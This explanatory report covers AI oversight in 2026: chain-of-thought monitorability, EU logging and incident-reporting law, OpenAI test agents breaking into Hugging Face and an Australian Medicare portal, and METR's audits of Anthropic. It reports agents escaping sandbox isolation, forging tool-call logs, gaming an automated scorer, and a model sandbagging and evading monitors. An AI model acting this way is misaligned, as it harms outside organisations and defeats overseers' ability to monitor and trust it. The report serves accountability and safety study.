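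The evidence from 2025 was fairly encouraging. Midway through the year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Anthropic researchers later tested whether models could reason about malicious tasks undetected, and found that monitoring both reasoning and outputs prevented this in the models of the time. In December, an OpenAI study with 13 evaluations found that reading chains of thought worked substantially better than reading actions alone, according to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing.

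Training is one reason for the fragility. If developers reward or penalise a model for what its chain of thought contains, it may learn to leave out incriminating text while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid training models this way, but both have done it by accident. Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured training software and froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from its accidents, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

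In September 2026, OpenAI announced that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

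OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to. The model sometimes succeeded when the task was sabotage, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. If it did this covertly without being instructed to, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it", according to a passage from the documentation quoted by Transformer, a publication on AI policy. These tests don't show how Astra behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

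In one of those evaluations, a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may well behave better, but the same result could occur if the monitor detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour. For example, if two models each misbehaved 100 times, and a monitor that relies on the chain of thought detected 80 cases from the first and 40 from the second, the second would get half as many flags for the same conduct. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to compare what the models did, such as the files they changed or the accounts they opened, rather than what they wrote about it.

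OpenAI responds that it relies mainly on training models to behave well and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It also says the results show a need for ways to check a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. Astra uses a looped transformer design, which repeats some of its internal calculations before it produces text. Several outside safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

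### What European law will require

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. The European Union's AI Act will set a minimum for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use to choose among job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may pose a risk, track its performance once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates when a deployer uses it.

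Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they each control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A regulator can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

The Act doesn't mention chains of thought or set a sampling rate for review. Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but a company could keep complete logs and read very few of them. The list of high-risk uses also omits a great deal, and would not normally include an AI agent that writes software for its own developer.

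These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that European safety rules already cover.

Six months is much longer than the 30 days Anthropic intends for its most capable models, but it is short for someone who first has to discover that she was harmed. If an applicant learns seven months after her rejection that an AI agent ranked her, the employer and the vendor may both have lawfully deleted the log.

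## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and who found them

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers belonging to other organisations. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had logs of both intrusions. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems within about two days, though it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion, and the government learned of it from OpenAI almost twelve weeks later.

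### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its cybersecurity tests apart from each other and off the internet. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI lists several early signs that this was failing. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other on a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and getting some forbidden access to the internet.

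On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered, although responders had come across it on 27 June.

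Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring had raised two correct alarms before the attack, but the tests continued.

OpenAI also says that its current system for reading chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company now knows what to look for. A new rule about what happens after an alert seems more relevant, because the alert of 27 June did reach a person. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is a false alarm. How disruptive this rule is depends on how many flags are false, and nearly all of them can be false when misconduct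 is rare.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals detected a suspicious combination of signals. The company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events.

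Commercial AI models refused to help with this analysis because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A victim with less expertise might have been unable to complete the analysis.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI system and had informed the police. It didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

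OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, about agents breaking into the company's own infrastructure. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

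The match was convincing because the two companies had made their records independently. OpenAI's alert came from its own systems, so it might well have found the credentials even if Hugging Face had said nothing. It would then have had more choice about whom to tell and when. But by 20 July Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and recorded the name of OpenAI's server.

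### What each investigator could see

On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a joint one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave, and Redwood Research studies ways to control AI systems that might misbehave. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist conducted the investigation.

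| Investigator | Access | Who paid | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, plus logs the attacker left behind | Itself | Did not know who ran the agents |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, logs and staff | Itself | Investigating its own failure |
| METR and Redwood | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers | Took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models | OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates and could redact the report |

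METR and Redwood were outside auditors with limited access inside OpenAI. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the research model that had carried out most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they say it was forthcoming.

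By refusing a fee, Wijk and colleagues avoided one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, who could lose a client by reporting violations. But even unpaid investigators have a reason to be agreeable if they depend on companies to invite them. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

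OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This is a useful safeguard because it gives readers some assurance from people who have seen the redacted passages.

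The two reports share a date but overlap only in part. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in June and early July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is more believable because it embarrasses the company and because JFrog and Hugging Face could contradict some of the dates if they were wrong. But no outsider has said publicly that they checked who saw the alert of 27 June or why the test continued.

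OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. In July it called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August it was describing the model as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. METR and Redwood attribute the second description to OpenAI and did not investigate whether the model would have contributed to later products.

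According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a fuller investigation should examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

### From message board to transcript

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began in July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

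These figures are limited by the data that OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection leaves out agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the board.

The investigators then tested whether the collection was complete, a check that Saladin's sales log also needed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the recorded actions accounted for a little over 90%.

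The weakness of both records is that they came from OpenAI systems the agents had interfered with. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had administrator control of the machines running it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the log recorded one command while the agent ran another. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the log shows "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. More skilful forgeries would be harder to find, so the true share may be higher.

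Hugging Face's records offer a partial check from outside OpenAI, but they are not wholly independent of the agents. The company says it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's link-blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

No one could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. One of these reviewers missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading label, but didn't make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators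 asked another reviewer about this, it suggested that the third reviewer's account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues didn't catch any reviewer lying, but they aren't confident they would have. The counts of agents and messages come from searching text and tracing names, which a person can spot-check. The researchers' account of what the agents were thinking depends much more on the reviewers' judgement.

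### Were the agents looking for answers?

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's August report similarly says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

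Their reasoning starts with the tasks. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the way the test requires. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that prove success, so they already had the answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a code by cheating. What they lacked was a convincing story. (They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI hadn't set it up to read transcripts.)

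This argument is persuasive because it uses what the agents did as well as what they wrote, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests and their solutions. An agent could want those for the answers or for clues about the scorer. Some agents may have joined only because others asked them to, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. Wijk and colleagues say only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

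The right fix for OpenAI depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would help. If they were trying to make cheating look legitimate, the test scores OpenAI uses to judge its models are also in doubt.

Motive probably matters less to legal responsibility. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the main American law against computer intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes the company had no malicious intent. A prosecutor would have to look at what OpenAI's people knew and intended. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are better evidence of that than any agent's chain of thought.

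### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Medicare intrusion happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light long after it. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the agent could not find what it needed in public, it got into the non-public part of the Medicare statistics portal. The portal holds national totals rather than patients' records.

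Emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament make it possible to date most of what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
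| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the intrusion | 97 |

(Accounts that date the intrusion to 18 June use American time.)

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review the logs of billions of training and evaluation runs. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters, but the refusals alerted nobody. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's investigation will examine why government systems missed the intrusion.

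OpenAI then waited another 29 days, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, and said the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file. A busy reader could have taken this for a routine tip about a software flaw.

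The government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready to.

Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with incomplete information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the intrusion "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

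A hearing like this can extract public admissions and promises, but the committee had no logs of its own to compare with Kwon's answers. Without logs, it is hard to resolve disagreements such as whether the model accessed credentials. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of this, but Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent did look at credentials. The newspaper may be mistaken, or OpenAI may have learned more since September. If Services Australia has kept its server's records, it could settle the point without relying on OpenAI.

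The government released the later documents, almost 100 pages in all, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They revealed the government's delays in handling OpenAI's warning, which neither side had much reason to publicise.

### Searching the old logs

When companies searched their old logs, they found more incidents. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review goes back to November 2025, covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day. Fresh scrutiny similarly exposed old frauds at Arthur Andersen's clients, but those companies had to hire new auditors, whereas OpenAI is searching its own logs.

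Anthropic's own review led it to disclose on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April, and software that one model planted ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

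Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. Google confirmed its case after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Press reports can lead a company to confirm something it might otherwise not have disclosed, which is what the *Financial Times* tried for years to get Wirecard to do.

| Case | Who detected it first | Delay | Evidence | Public confirmation |
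|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | About two days | The victim's security signals, later matched with OpenAI's files | Victim on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days to detect, 83 to notify | Old logs of agent runs | Australian government, 24 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Old logs of tests | Anthropic, 30 July |
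| New South Wales government | OpenAI | Notified within 48 hours, by its own account | Live monitoring of agents in training | By the hearing on 6 October |

The New South Wales case is the most encouraging of these. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they misuse the internet, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If this is accurate, the company cut the time it took to notify a victim from 83 days to two.

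As with company fraud, these are only the cases that somebody found, so a company with no known intrusions may have well-behaved agents or may have searched poorly. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing in them like OpenAI's intrusions. That is stronger evidence than an untested assurance, but it is still a company's report on itself. Australian agencies could check it by searching their own server records for traffic from AI companies' networks.

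### Would the law have required a report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition depends on actual harm. An incident counts if loss of control over a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk materializes, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm from the Medicare intrusion was far below all of these thresholds.

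SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face might be covered, since agents falsified their transcripts during a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that a few experimental forgeries don't make a catastrophe more likely. The developer judges first whether an incident must be reported, and if it decides not to report one, people who would disagree may never learn of it.

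New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that involves serious harm to people, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. An intrusion into a statistics portal in Australia would be hard to fit into that definition. It is also unclear how the Act would treat the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was not on the market.

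If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare case and run from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the European code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August. OpenAI would have missed the latest by two weeks. All three sets of rules require a report to a government office, but none requires the company to notify the organisation whose system its agent entered, and Services Australia needed that notice.

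Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. Such a scheme would be hard to enforce when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion. Suppose that telling a victim does a company 10 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, and that staying silent does 100 if the truth comes out. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected harm from silence is 5 units, so the company is better off staying silent. A fine for concealment would have to add more than 100 units to change that. If employees or inspectors raised the chance of exposure to 15%, the expected harm from silence would be 15 units even without a fine, which is more than the harm from telling the victim.

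## METR's inspections inside Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build their next ones. If this speeds up their research a great deal, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders might not notice, because a company's research can speed up for months without causing a visible incident such as a break-in, and the evidence is in the company's own records. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, the nonprofit that had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, to examine those records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but little of the supporting evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

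### An earlier review

METR had already checked Anthropic's account of this risk once. In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This minor error matters more in a small sample, and readers who see only a summary of the results cannot catch it.

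METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do the research alone. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

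From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the possibility overlooked in the February report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year's work for one person.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for models it had not released, figures on the computing power used in training, and estimates of how efficiently its training methods turned that power into better models. METR's team also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys and forecasts. They held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of subjects, which were agreed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. The blogger thezvi, who quotes METR's account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that two Anthropic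 researchers also spent substantial time collecting data for METR and discussing it.

In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores. Nobody repeated a random sample of those tests, unlike in Gujarat, where the engineering colleges repeated a random sample of chimney readings. METR's staff could ask how Anthropic had produced a number and whether it fitted the other numbers, but they could have missed wrong scores that were consistent with each other.

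Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a check it had planned with METR of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But an auditor has less control over what she verifies if part of her assignment can be dropped midway.

### About twice as fast

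METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team agreed with the estimate.

The main public evidence is an index. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, known as AECI. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

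acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

If the score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

The confidence interval accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the tests are. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic adapts its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

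The estimated acceleration depends on the earlier growth rate as much as the recent one. In the example above, if 10 points a year was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13, the acceleration would be only about 1.5. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for this reason, and also because the index rewards tasks that are easy to check, while much of research consists of deciding what to try next. The estimate could also be too low, since METR found signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models are in practice.

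Inside access mattered most for the models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. METR dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. The newer models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. According to thezvi, someone with only the public models could still argue this.

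### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried many more.

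In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably gave these polls very little weight. Employees answered with an emoji, and a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for it to run. Anthropic staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

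For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though staff described some early signs that this might change. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

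METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes the result somewhat more credible. Readers would still need to see what changed their minds to judge whether the change was justified.

### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic had published its own assessment in August, in a risk report covering February to July. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the baseline was the speed of the same work without AI. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

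METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

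The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 difference and Anthropic had stated its own doubts only in the private version. METR found no false numbers, and it could catch the problem only because it had access to both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

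Anthropic also published figures in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new model releases. These figures are easy to confuse because they don't all measure the same thing.

| Where the figure comes from | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Research with AI compared with the same research without it | Significantly faster, less than 2 |
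| Anthropic's August report, private version | The same | Just below 2, plausibly more |
| METR, using the private version | One leading indicator of acceleration | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Overall speed-up, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration on the index | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment in November | Growth of the index since October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
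| METR's overall judgement in November | Current progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the two figures on the index, 1.7 and 1.9, differ because METR included data from newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The August figure and METR's overall judgement could both be right. Suppose progress has doubled from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 units, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the factor of 2 in Anthropic's report. But if progress has tripled, as METR thinks possible, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. Both figures would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. METR's estimates are too imprecise to determine whether AI has multiplied Anthropic's progress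 by more or less than 2.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

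Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

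Anthropic's argument for the redactions is serious, because an explanation of why its research has sped up could help its competitors do the same, whereas a factory can publish how much it pollutes without teaching anyone to pollute more. The argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for which reason. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

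Readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another careful expert could have come to different conclusions from the same files, but outsiders can't ask one to review them.

They also have to trust Anthropic about whatever it didn't show METR. If an auditor reads a passage that the company later redacts, she can still confirm that it exists and supports her conclusion, but she can't vouch for a file she was never given. A footnote about redactions doesn't account for such files.

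A textile plant in Gujarat always benefits from a low reading, but it is hard to guess which way Anthropic would want to shade the evidence. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors may welcome a company whose models improve twice as fast. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down, and a high figure could bring the company closer to restrictions under its own safety policy. These opposing incentives are somewhat reassuring, though they may not cancel out.

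McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including how it stands against its safety policy. That could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would be reporting on itself, so the value of the analysis would depend on how much of the underlying evidence the company chooses to include.

### Evaluators with company laptops

On 15 October, while the acceleration assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a separate and more permanent arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. An outside assessor who works inside an AI company on these terms is called an embedded evaluator. Amodei had proposed the idea in September,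 and OpenAI has promised something similar.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may dispute these redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The agreement for the acceleration assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the new terms, as written, restrict Anthropic much more. Under them, Anthropic might have had to leave more of the evidence in that assessment, depending on how narrow the categories really are.

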